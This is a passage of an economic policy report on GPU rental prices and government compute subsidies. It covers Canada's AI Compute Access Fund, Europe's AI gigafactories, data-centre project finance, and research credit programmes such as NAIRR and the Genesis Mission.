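The B200 column can't be read as a single series, because it would then show rent rising by about 160% in seven months. The data company Silicon Data found that spot rents rose by 28% between May and November, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. It also found that rents rose by 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. Most of the gap between the indexes must therefore come from differences in what they measure.

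Advertised prices leave out the discounts that customers negotiate, and they include offers that nobody accepts. The completed-rental index gives more weight to larger deals. Some indexes also mix contract lengths, or mix spot (interruptible) rental with on-demand rental. 吳's *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (2026) reports that the financial data company S&P Global launched daily prices in December 2026 that separate the two types of rental for four Nvidia chips. China has a separate market, where Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) describes inconsistent hardware and opaque transaction prices, so the dollar prices in the table are a poor guide to what a Shanghai voucher buys.

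### A market split by cluster size

By late November there were signs of a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents out part of its capacity, cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to about 35%. It also reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, twelve times the number of chips in Sarvam's cluster. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300, two of Nvidia's newest chips, fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types.

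SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that there were now two markets. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an obvious interest in saying that SpaceX's best product is still scarce, but his account is at least plausible, because SpaceX had just cut its own small-cluster prices and SemiAnalysis had described a year in which long contracts absorbed nearly all new capacity.

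If he is right, who gains from a subsidy depends on the size of the job. A typical Canadian recipient needs about 20 chips and rents in the market where providers are cutting prices to find customers, so it should keep nearly all of its award. Sarvam's 4,096 chips would also fall just below his dividing line. The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier needs 32,500 linked H100s, so its developer rents in the market where prices are rising and the provider is more likely to capture the subsidy.

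Large clusters may become easier to find. 华尔街见闻 reports that buyers can now order 20,000 GB300s for delivery from February 2027. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so 20,000 of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Three new sources of supply account for the change. Nvidia and its partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, some of it for short-term rental. New American export rules have also freed up about 300 megawatts previously rented to foreign customers.

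A shorter contract lowers the total commitment, but no voucher would cover it. Renting 20,000 chips for one year would cost about $1.9 billion at the $10.85 an hour that EconoTimes gives for the closely related B300.

### The leading labs as rival bidders

OpenAI and Anthropic have much more influence on rents than any subsidy does. Josh You of Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of the 30% rise in GPU-hour prices in the first months of 2026. In the spring Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The maximum annual payment is about sixteen times the three governments' $950 million.

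Even so, the leading labs did not hold most of the world's chips. You estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the range given earlier, excluding chips awaiting installation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the operating total, and the five leading labs, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. He calls these estimates more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data, mainly because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between AI labs, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

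The rest could in principle go to other developers, but the leaders are buying faster than the supply grows. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. In a simple illustration by You, two companies together start with 20% of the stock and keep growing at those rates. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, since the industry may not be able to keep building at that speed.

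Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, also of Epoch AI, asked in May 2026 whether a compute crunch was coming, and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Later results on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page are mixed. In October, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, slower than OpenAI's own growth had been. But the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Providers can evidently get more work from each unit of compute, which eases a shortage of inference but does much less for a developer that needs a training cluster.

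A bidding war between labs affects a firm with a voucher more than any change in rents caused by the subsidy itself. Suppose a voucher covers half of a firm's bill and rents then rise by 40%, as they did for one-year H100 contracts after October 2025. The firm would pay 70% of the old full price, so its saving relative to that price would shrink from 50% to 30%, even if the vouchers had no effect on the market.

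### How a price rise erodes a fixed award

The loss is greater when the award is a fixed sum. According to Ornn, the price of renting an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September 2026. An award of $1 million bought about 372,000 GPU-hours at the start of that month and 305,000 at the end, 18% fewer. An award of about $189 million would have just covered a training run of 10^26 FLOP in August but fallen $41 million short in September.

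정 attributes the price rise to firms that turned to the H100 because they could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. In a shortage, older chips become expensive too, leaving the firms with the smallest budgets nothing cheaper to move to. This complicates the usual advice that small developers should make do with older hardware.

Slow programmes expose their recipients to more risk from rising prices. Canada's first applicants had to submit their budgets by the end of July 2025, when SemiAnalysis put H100 contracts at $1.70 to $2.00 an hour. By April 2026, the month before the first awards were announced, the range was $2.10 to $2.70. The midpoint had risen by 30%, so a fixed budget bought 23% fewer hours. Firms that had already signed a contract at the old rate avoided the increase, and the government's contract requirement may have protected some recipients in this way.

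Fixed cash awards can also gain value when rents fall. On SemiAnalysis' composite prices, a firm that won an award in late 2023 and spent it in early 2026 got more than twice as many GPU-hours as it would have at the start. But waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals are releasing new models. An allocation of GPU-hours shifts the price risk from the recipient to whoever owns or rents the machine. A government could instead tie cash awards to a published rent index, but it would have to choose among indexes that differ. In the same week of October, one put the hourly rent of an H100 at $2.74 and another put it at $3.53.

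### Evidence from research subsidies

The closest evidence on who gains from such a subsidy comes from scientists' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) noted that most research spending goes to salaries. The number of trained scientists changes slowly, so if the government suddenly pays for more research, employers may bid up the pay of existing scientists.

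Goolsbee tested this by comparing the incomes of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, with changes in federal research spending. Their pay rose significantly when spending rose, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depends heavily on defence budgets. He concluded that conventional estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30–50% too high.

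He also argued that the subsidies discourage private research, because firms without federal money have to pay the higher salaries too. Those firms are like the unsubsidised users in the second row of the table, who pay 25% more for their chips.

Goolsbee's percentages do not apply to compute. The American government paid for a large fraction of the country's research, so θ was far higher than it is for chip subsidies in the world market. Export controls aside, chips also cross borders more easily than scientists, and manufacturers can expand production in less time than it takes to train a physicist. His result applies better to a closed domestic market, where the government may pay for much of the demand and providers cannot quickly get more chips. Over a few months, supply in such a market could be even less flexible than in the one he studied, since scientists can at least work longer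 hours.

To measure pass-through for compute directly, a researcher would need the rents that similar firms paid with and without a subsidy, for the same chip, cluster size and contract length. Little of this data is public. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* says that few well-constructed rent indexes exist besides its own. SemiAnalysis has an interest in saying so because it sells its index, but the disagreements above support the claim. Governments are better placed to collect the data. ISED already collects its applicants' compute contracts, and the November 2026 change in Canada's rates is a natural test. If sovereign providers' rents now rise faster than those of other providers in Canada, the difference is a rough measure of how much of the extra subsidy the providers keep. Because the rent of an H100 can move by 22% in a month, the test would detect a rise of 25% but probably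 not one of 1%.

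## How rental subsidies and capacity programmes affect each other

Governments that subsidise rental often help to finance new data centres too. Whether a subsidy leads to more computing depends on how many chips are free when the money arrives. Recipients may also be unable to use the new data centres if other customers have already leased the space. These two conditions, free chips and unleased space, give four possible combinations.

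| Combination | Rent | Use of the chips | Access | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, idle chips | Barely moves | Rises | Improves for firms whose work suits the idle chips | Local data centres in China |
| Subsidy, no idle chips | Rises | Already at its limit | Chips pass from unsubsidised users to subsidised ones | Canada in November 2026 |
| New chips, no subsidised users | Falls if supply outgrows demand | High if a tenant signs in advance | Large tenants first, others through the chips they give up | Hut 8's campus in Texas |
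| Subsidy and new chips together | Depends on which arrives first | High if the recipients sign in advance | Recipients get a reserved share | Cohere at CoreWeave's site in Ontario |

### Subsidies where chips are idle

A provider with idle chips can serve a new customer without turning anyone away, so the recipient keeps nearly all of the subsidy. But a voucher can be an expensive way to fill a data centre. Suppose a centre has 1,000 chips and rents out 500 of them at $4 an hour, and the government starts paying every customer $2 per chip-hour. If a 10% price change alters demand by 4%, as in the earlier example, customers now rent 600 chips. The government spends $1,200 an hour, $1,000 of it on chips that customers were already renting. Each of the 100 extra chips therefore costs the government $12 an hour, three times the full rent.

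The centre could also keep its chips in use by cutting its price, since an extra hour costs it little beyond electricity. A voucher gives it less reason to cut the price.

China's industry ministry evidently thinks the country has too many data centres of the wrong kind. In 2025 it offered subsidies and other support to companies and institutes working on 22 computing technologies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation, *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, that the ministry's aims for individual data centres include reducing overcapacity and meeting market needs. The ministry probably wouldn't aim to reduce overcapacity if most centres were full, but this doesn't show how many chips are idle.

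Chinese cities began offering vouchers when the big internet platforms were hoarding chips, so there may have been a shortage and a glut of chips at the same time. Idle chips in a local centre are little help to a firm that needs faster ones, or more of them in one place. The ministry's campaign also covers high-speed links between data centres, which would make scattered chips easier to use. Vouchers can steer firms towards underused centres, and Wenzhou's higher rate for domestically controlled computing may have that effect, but vouchers cannot turn several small centres into a training cluster.

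Uptake in India stayed low even at about a third of the baseline price, which is clearer evidence that a low price is not enough. The 38,000 GPUs on India's list outnumber the 32,500 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but they are of many types and belong to many companies.

### Subsidies where every chip is taken

Canada had the opposite problem in November 2026, when Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab complained that hardly anyone had capacity to sell at any price. BetaKit cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the country has 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity. The *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, specifies 120 megawatts for sites with 75,000 H100-equivalents and 150 megawatts for sites with 100,000. At those ratios, 300 megawatts could power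 190,000 to 200,000 H100s, about six times as many as the 10^26 run needs. Canada therefore has more than enough chips for a single run, but other customers have reserved them.

A subsidy in such a market mostly moves chips from one user to another, and a firm that no provider will serve cannot use the subsidy.

Under the first phase of the AI Compute Access Fund, such firms could rent abroad and still claim half the cost until March 2027. The November 2026 rules require the provider to be based in Canada. Rents for small clusters were starting to fall elsewhere that month, but a firm that could find no capacity in Canada could not use its subsidy to rent at those lower prices.

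### Why new chips go to large customers

A company that builds a data centre pays for land, power, buildings and perhaps chips long before it collects any rent, so it usually borrows. In project finance, its lenders rely on the income of one project for repayment instead of the whole company. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner writes in *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) that this can work when customers have committed to a fixed amount of capacity or signed take-or-pay contracts. In other deals, a guarantee or a finance lease backs the debt, and the lenders rely on the company behind it for repayment.

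Lenders then ask whether the customer will still be paying in ten years. Hut 8, an American data centre company, signed a 15-year lease with an investment-grade tenant at its Beacon Point site in Texas, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase*. It borrowed $4.25 billion for the campus at 6.129% interest, according to Converge Digest's *Hut 8 secures $4.25B investment-grade financing for 352 MW campus*. Moody's rated the debt investment grade before the first hall had opened. The lease brings in an average of $653 million a year, two and a half times the first year's interest of about $260 million.

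A start-up can sign the same contract, but if it has only enough cash for one year, its promise to pay rent for five is worth little more than one year's rent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*, reports that even long customer commitments have often not been enough for AI companies with little capital to get financing. BetaKit says Canadian builders can currently choose among buyers, and a builder choosing between a start-up and an established foreign company has an obvious reason to prefer the latter.

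The start-up can rent only the capacity that large customers have not reserved. It may pay more, wait longer or train a smaller model, so it earns less and is no more creditworthy when the next data centre needs tenants. Sean Mullin, who helped design Canada's compute strategy, described this to BetaKit as a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem".

New capacity can still help firms that never rent any of it. When a large AI company moves to newer chips, it may give up its old ones, as Anthropic did with about 50,000 H200s. Similarly, people who move into expensive new flats free up older ones. Chips one generation old are good enough for a company that fine-tunes models, but a company trying to reach the frontier would be renting chips its rivals had just given up.

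### Why a voucher paid afterwards does not help

Providers increasingly ask for money up front as well as a long contract. Aran Khanna, chief executive of the start-up Archera, said in December 2026 that customers who want Nvidia's B300 chips have to commit for two years and pay 25% to 30% in advance (Stevens (2026), in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Archera insures customers against commitments they can't use, so Khanna benefits from making those commitments sound risky, but the two-year term he describes is consistent with the one- to three-year contracts that Nvidia's partners were signing.

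Ten B300s do at least as much work as the 20 H100s that an average Canadian award helps to rent. At $10.85 an hour each, they would cost $1.9 million over two years, and the firm would have to pay $475,000 to $570,000 of that upfront. Canada's fund would reimburse some of the upfront payment months later. According to ISED, the fund does not cover prepayments for any period after the funding agreement ends, so a firm with a year of funding left would have to pay for the second year of a two-year prepayment itself.

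The bigger weakness is that the voucher does not protect the lender. The government reimburses the firm only after the firm has paid its provider. If the firm runs out of cash in the tenth month and stops paying, it can claim no more subsidy, so the public money stops just when the provider needs it. Paying the voucher in advance, directly to the provider, would solve the start-up's cash problem, but would protect the lender only while the voucher lasted.

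### Pools, guarantees and offtake commitments

Start-ups could look safer to lenders if they signed rental contracts as a group. Suppose 50 start-ups want 20 chips each, and each has a 20% chance of dropping out before the contract ends. A lender that relies on rent from only one of them has a 20% chance of losing that income. If the 50 share a contract for 1,000 chips and drop out independently of each other, there is an almost 99% chance that at least 34 remain, so the lender could count on about two-thirds of the rent.

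AI start-ups would probably not fail independently. If investors lost interest in AI, many would run out of money at the same time, when rents were falling and the provider could not easily find new customers. Pooling protects the lender against the failure of one company but not against a downturn across the industry, and that remaining risk is the better argument for involving a government.

Under a guarantee, or backstop, the government pays only what customers leave unpaid. Under an offtake commitment, it buys the chip time itself and resells it or gives it away. A commitment to rent 1,000 H100s for five years at $2.74 an hour costs $120 million. If users pay for 80% of the hours, the government's net cost is $24 million under either arrangement.

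Falling rents would be more expensive. If the market price halved after two years, users would want to pay the new price, and the government could lose $36 million over the remaining three years. This is realistic, since H100 rents fell by more than half between late 2023 and early 2026. The government could reduce the risk by signing a shorter contract, but that would support less debt.

In its November 2026 budget, Canada promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute through backstops and offtake agreements. Officials have not settled the details. According to BetaKit, they seem likely to pool companies and guarantee a buyer for the computing those companies have committed to. Ottawa has used similar tools for mining and carbon capture.

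At the ratios in the EU tender, 500 megawatts could power 310,000 to 330,000 H100s, enough for about ten simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Renting them would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year at the baseline price. If users left a fifth of that unpaid, a full guarantee would cost the government around $1.5 billion a year, twice the value of the whole AI Compute Access Fund. The government could limit its exposure by guaranteeing only part of the rent, as governments often do with loans.

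Mullin thinks the target is reasonable because it could be spread over several projects, and because 500 megawatts may be only a small share of Canadian demand by 2028 or 2029. The telecoms company Bell alone aims to build 1.2 gigawatts in Saskatchewan.

There are reasons to doubt that it will happen. In December 2024 the previous government promised C$15 billion in debt and equity for data centres, but The Logic reports that the programme never launched. Officials were discussing revenue guarantees and offtake agreements at the time of the 2025 budget, a year before the 500-megawatt pledge.

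Canada has paired a subsidised user with a new data centre once, when its award to Cohere helped pay for capacity at CoreWeave's site in Cambridge, Ontario. Cohere could cover the other two-thirds of the project's cost. The 500-megawatt plan also needs to work for companies with far less money, which will be harder.

### Nvidia as a source of credit

Nvidia has an interest in breaking the loop because companies that cannot borrow cannot buy its chips. In July 2026 it began offering cloud companies large numbers of chips without requiring full payment upfront. In return, according to Stanciuc, it takes a share of their rental income from the chips on top of its normal sales revenue. The offer also includes credit support, in which a financially stronger company backs some of a weaker one's obligations.

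A cloud company with such support can take on riskier customers, because it has less debt to repay if one of them fails. But the support is offered to the cloud company, which may still prefer large customers to small ones. Someone also has to cover the cost of Nvidia's share of the revenue, quite possibly the start-up through higher rent.

Nvidia then announced a much larger plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI data centres, in partnership with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. EuroHPC puts the cost of one of its planned gigafactories at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, so $500 billion could pay for up to about a hundred of them. No rental subsidy is close to this size. But the investors will still want contracts with customers who can pay, so the money could simply build more data centres for the same few tenants.

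A chipmaker's guarantee is also risky to rely on, because if demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia would have to honour its promises while its own sales were falling. A government's tax revenue depends much less on the price of a GPU-hour, so its guarantee would be worth more when lenders most need one.

Archera sells a small private version of the same protection. A customer makes a bigger commitment to get a bigger discount, and Archera keeps part of the saving as its premium and pays for whatever the customer does not use. It is now extending this cover to neoclouds. A government could subsidise such premiums for start-ups at a fraction of the cost of their rent, though Archera, with $15 million of new funding, could not absorb the failure of a frontier-scale contract.

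### Canada's preference for its own providers

The 80% subsidy for sovereign providers is industrial policy as well as support for users. Evan Solomon, the minister, said it helps create the demand that supports investment in Canadian-owned infrastructure (BetaKit).

Ottawa reached its present definition of "sovereign" in stages. In June 2025 it went by location, so foreign companies' data centres in Canada counted as domestic. In January 2026 the government invited proposals for large data centres and asked who would own and control them. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign large scale AI data centres* (2026) lists ownership and control as one consideration alongside the workforce, the location of the headquarters and the use of Canadian suppliers. In June 2026 the national AI strategy called for sovereign infrastructure to operate under Canadian control and law.

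The November rules made ownership a condition of the top rate. A provider now qualifies only if Canadians own and operate it, decisions about it are made in Canada, and it stores and processes data there (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). The rate for Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies is 50%. A spokesperson for ISED told McIntyre that the definition applies only to this fund. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants the government to use similar criteria for all federal contracts.

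The preference can make a more expensive provider look cheaper. Suppose a foreign-owned provider in Canada charges $1 million for a job and a Canadian-owned one charges $1.3 million.

| | Foreign-owned provider | Canadian-owned provider |
|---|---|---|
| Total bill | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Government pays | $500,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Firm pays | $500,000 | $260,000 |

The firm saves $240,000 by choosing the more expensive provider, and the government pays $540,000 more. The $300,000 difference goes to the provider. That may be a reasonable price for building up a domestic industry if Canadian providers use the income to expand and later manage without it, but it is a poor deal if they just charge more for the chips they already have.

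The firm may also face drawbacks that are not on the bill, such as having to move its software, wait for newer chips or accept a smaller cluster. These matter little to a company with 20 GPUs but a lot to one that needs thousands.

The extra demand is also small. If firms used all the money left in the fund in late November to rent from Canadian-owned providers, at the 80% rate, their bills would total about C$1.1 billion. That would rent about 11,000 H100s for three years, or roughly 17 megawatts of capacity. The subsidy could help a small provider grow, but it would fill only about 3% of the 500 megawatts the government wants.

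Supporters of the ownership rule have a serious argument about control. Dan Shannon, a critic of the government's data centre policy, points out in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (2026) that American law can compel companies with operations in the United States to hand over data held in Canada. He also notes that Canadian-owned data centres would still depend on Nvidia's chips and software. Ownership therefore addresses only one of these two kinds of foreign influence.

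Cohere's award shows how hard it is to combine Canadian ownership with the newest hardware. The award, Canada's largest for compute, paid for chips from CoreWeave, an American company. An internal ISED document described by Shannon suggests that CoreWeave became the partner because it had early access to Nvidia's latest GPUs. CoreWeave would not qualify as sovereign under the November definition used by Canada's rental fund, which now puts such providers at a disadvantage.

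### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European Union mostly subsidises machines and then decides who may use them. EuroHPC, owned jointly by the EU and the participating countries, oversees 19 AI Factories, centres that combine access to a supercomputer with help for its users. They represent a €2.6 billion investment across 16 countries, according to EuroHPC's presentation slides. The centres give start-ups and small companies free, customised support.

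The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, almost six times as many as Sarvam's cluster in India. A second very large machine, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

The planned gigafactories would be larger. EuroHPC wants to support four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases. The table shows how long a training run would take if it used the whole site at 40% utilisation.

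| Site | H100-equivalents | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run the size of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 4 months | 38 months |
| Medium gigafactory, phase 1 | 25,000 | 4 months | 36 months |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 | 40,000 | 2.4 months | 23 months |
| Medium gigafactory, phase 2 | 75,000 | 1.3 months | 12 months |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 | 100,000 | 1 month | 9 months |

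JUPITER could already host a run of 10^26 FLOP if its operators excluded all other users for four months. Only a completed large gigafactory would finish a run the size of Astra's within nine months, the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. The figures are minimums, and bidders can build more capacity without extra EU money.

Access to the chips is a tighter limit than their number. The EU and national governments will buy a share of each gigafactory's computing time, paying over five years, and private customers will use the rest. For a large site's first phase, the EU contributes €200 million and the participating countries must at least match it. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro and the baseline rent, the combined minimum of €400 million buys 168 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 3,800 chips continuously for five years, or less than a tenth of the site's capacity.

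At large sites, 40% of the public time will initially go to ready-made AI services rather than training. EuroHPC considers these services, such as access to existing models, most useful to public administrations and small companies. The other 60% comes to about 20 million GPU-hours a year, so a single training run of 10^26 FLOP would use three and a half years' worth.

EuroHPC anticipated that some users would need many chips at once. When public authorities ask, the tender requires the operator only to make its best efforts to provide a "single, undivided allocation" for exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training large general-purpose models, and it leaves the details to mutual agreement. An operator that had promised most of its chips to commercial customers could truthfully say it had none to spare. A frontier developer would need a firm reservation that specifies the dates and the number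 of chips.

A European developer with enough private money could instead sign up as a commercial customer, but lenders usually prefer large, established tenants. The tender allows American cloud companies to become anchor customers, whose early commitments help a site raise money, and exempts the services they sell from most of the sovereignty rules. Operators must still screen the users of those services for security risks. EuroHPC also allows a site to start with few customers if the bidder has a timetable for admitting more. These concessions make the sites easier to finance, but they risk letting large foreign companies take much of the capacity in the first years.

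Europe's public commitment is also smaller than the headline investment of €30 billion. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and countries are supposed to match it. The rest of the EU's share depends on a long-term budget that governments haven't agreed on, so the sites with 75,000 and 100,000 chips may never get their planned public support.

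EuroHPC JU's earlier guidance, *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, offered builders a choice between money up front for computing equipment and an offtake contract paid over about five years. The final tender provides for periodic payments that start when the site opens. This protects taxpayers if a project fails during construction, but leaves the builder to borrow against the government's promise to pay. That should be easier than borrowing against a contract with a start-up, because a government is a very creditworthy customer.

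### Months for a subsidy, years for a data centre

No gigafactory had a builder in early December 2026. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, but EuroHPC opened the formal tender only in July 2026. It then moved the 12 November deadline to 3 December for large sites and to 4 February 2027 for medium ones, the latter to give countries time to approve their budgets. Builders have up to 18 months after signing contracts to begin operating. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target, which looks optimistic for the medium sites. If their builders sign in the summer of 2027 and take the full 18 months, those sites will open around the end of 2028.

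Canada's public supercomputer is moving at a similar pace. The government funded it in the 2024 budget and began taking applications to develop it in April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

A rental subsidy can take effect much faster than a capacity programme, since the chips are already running. Beijing E-Town deducts its model subsidy as firms use the service. Canada's fund took 17 months from its announcement to its first public list of awards, but most of that time went to administration, which a government can shorten more easily than the time needed to build a power supply.

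Governments usually subsidise rental first because it is faster than building data centres. But until the new data centres open, the supply of chips is nearly fixed, so a subsidy adds the least computing and raises rental prices the most. Governments could get more from the early money by expanding machines that already have buildings and power. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* set aside up to C$200 million for this.

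Governments could also promise subsidies now for chips that arrive later, and builders could show that promise to lenders. Canada's first awards, by contrast, end by 31 March 2028, before most of the capacity in Mullin's 2028–2029 horizon is likely to open.

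## What research compute grants and cloud credits have achieved

Research agencies and cloud companies gave away computer time long before governments offered AI vouchers. Academics have used some of it to train complete language models, so we can compare the computer time donated with the models it produced. For firms, the best evidence on whether a small subsidy has any effect comes from two older voucher schemes that chose recipients at random.

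### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds academic research, launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. Eleven federal agencies and 25 private partners contributed, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. The pilot does not pay researchers for their work.

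CSET estimated in 2024 that AI projects had received about 3.3 million hours on the pilot's first machines. Some were GPU-hours and others were node-hours, where a node-hour is an hour on a whole server with several chips. If every chip ran at its peak speed, these hours would provide 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they would provide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the frontier yardstick, divided among many projects. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the combined speed, and the government planned to retire it that October.

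Newer machines have since joined. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists H100-class chips on five federally funded systems, 1,360 in total. The largest group, 608 chips in Texas, would take 13 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, even with no other users.

Individual awards are small. NVIDIA's contribution provides at least four DGX machines for at least a month, according to AINauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Each machine has eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours, a fifteenth of what an average Canadian award provides.

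*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of training slides for applicants, gives a similar impression. One sample request, labeled excellent, is for 50,000 GPU-hours and 25,000 hours on another type of chip to carry out 200 training runs. Another is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to answer the public's questions about a data service for a year. These are teaching examples, not actual awards. The pilot set no upper limit on requests, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but NAIRR didn't have the machines for a frontier-scale run.

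When NSF announced the first 35 projects in the National AI Research Resource pilot, its director said reviewers had approved 50 but there weren't yet enough resources for all of them (FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*). The pilot has since grown to more than 800 projects, according to NSF.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent. In September, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced that it will lead an operations center, for which NSF has awarded $35 million over five years. That money pays for running the service, not for research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends on computers that agencies fund separately and on donations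 from companies.

### What researchers may do with donated credits

The companies' gifts to the pilot differed in kind as well as in size.

| Donor | Gift | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud | Researchers' own training and inference |
| Microsoft | $20 million of Azure credits, plus access to its models | Azure services |
| Voltage Park | One million H100-hours | Researchers' own training and inference |
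| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of model access | Research on AI safety, evaluation and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 of model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black and minority-serving colleges |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for ten researchers | Climate-related projects |

The most useful donation for training came from Voltage Park, a neocloud. Its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* describes a gift of one million H100-hours, which would cost $2.7 million at the baseline price. Those hours could deliver 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than all the machine time in CSET's estimate.

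Credits for model access, like China's model vouchers, help people study frontier models but not make them. The credits provide no chips for training, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor.

Donors can also stop providing compute. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 slides listed the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "On Pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026. A research group that had built its software around one of them had to move its work elsewhere or wait.

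The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science, has attracted far larger promises. In October 2026 the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits from 11 partners, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, according to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin attributes the whole $2.4 billion to these five companies, but their pledges total only $2 billion, so the other six partners presumably account for the rest.

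At the baseline price, $2.4 billion would rent enough H100s for 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than GPT-6 Astra's training run used, but this greatly overstates the compute available to train any one model. Nvidia will spread its share over five years and divide it between university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). It hasn't published the split. An unknown part of the total is tools and model access, and the companies valued their own contributions.

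It is also unclear how the companies will set chips aside for scientists. They sell the same machine time to commercial customers, so scientists could find their credits hard to use in a shortage if no chips are reserved for them. An earlier set of partner commitments, worth more than $800 million, included expertise and research partnerships as well as compute, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

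The Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). If the first 278 awards used up the $293 million in that funding call, they averaged about $1 million each, which would have to cover far more than computing. Large teams had to include a private-sector partner. This probably brings in expertise, but it also introduces publicly funded scientists to the partners' products.

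Whether Genesis adds to American research is disputed. Its director, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports were right, some scientists would be exchanging grants they could spend on anything for credits they can spend with only one company.

### Language models trained on granted machines

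Through its TPU Research Cloud, Google lends researchers its own AI chips, called TPUs, and expects them to publish their results. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online, used the program to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and released the weights in June 2021. The run took about five weeks on 128 chips, or roughly 110,000 chip-hours. The developers put the training compute at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

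GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, which was then a year old. Its main advantage was that anyone could download it. The software company Databricks still used GPT-J as the base for the Dolly model it released in 2023.

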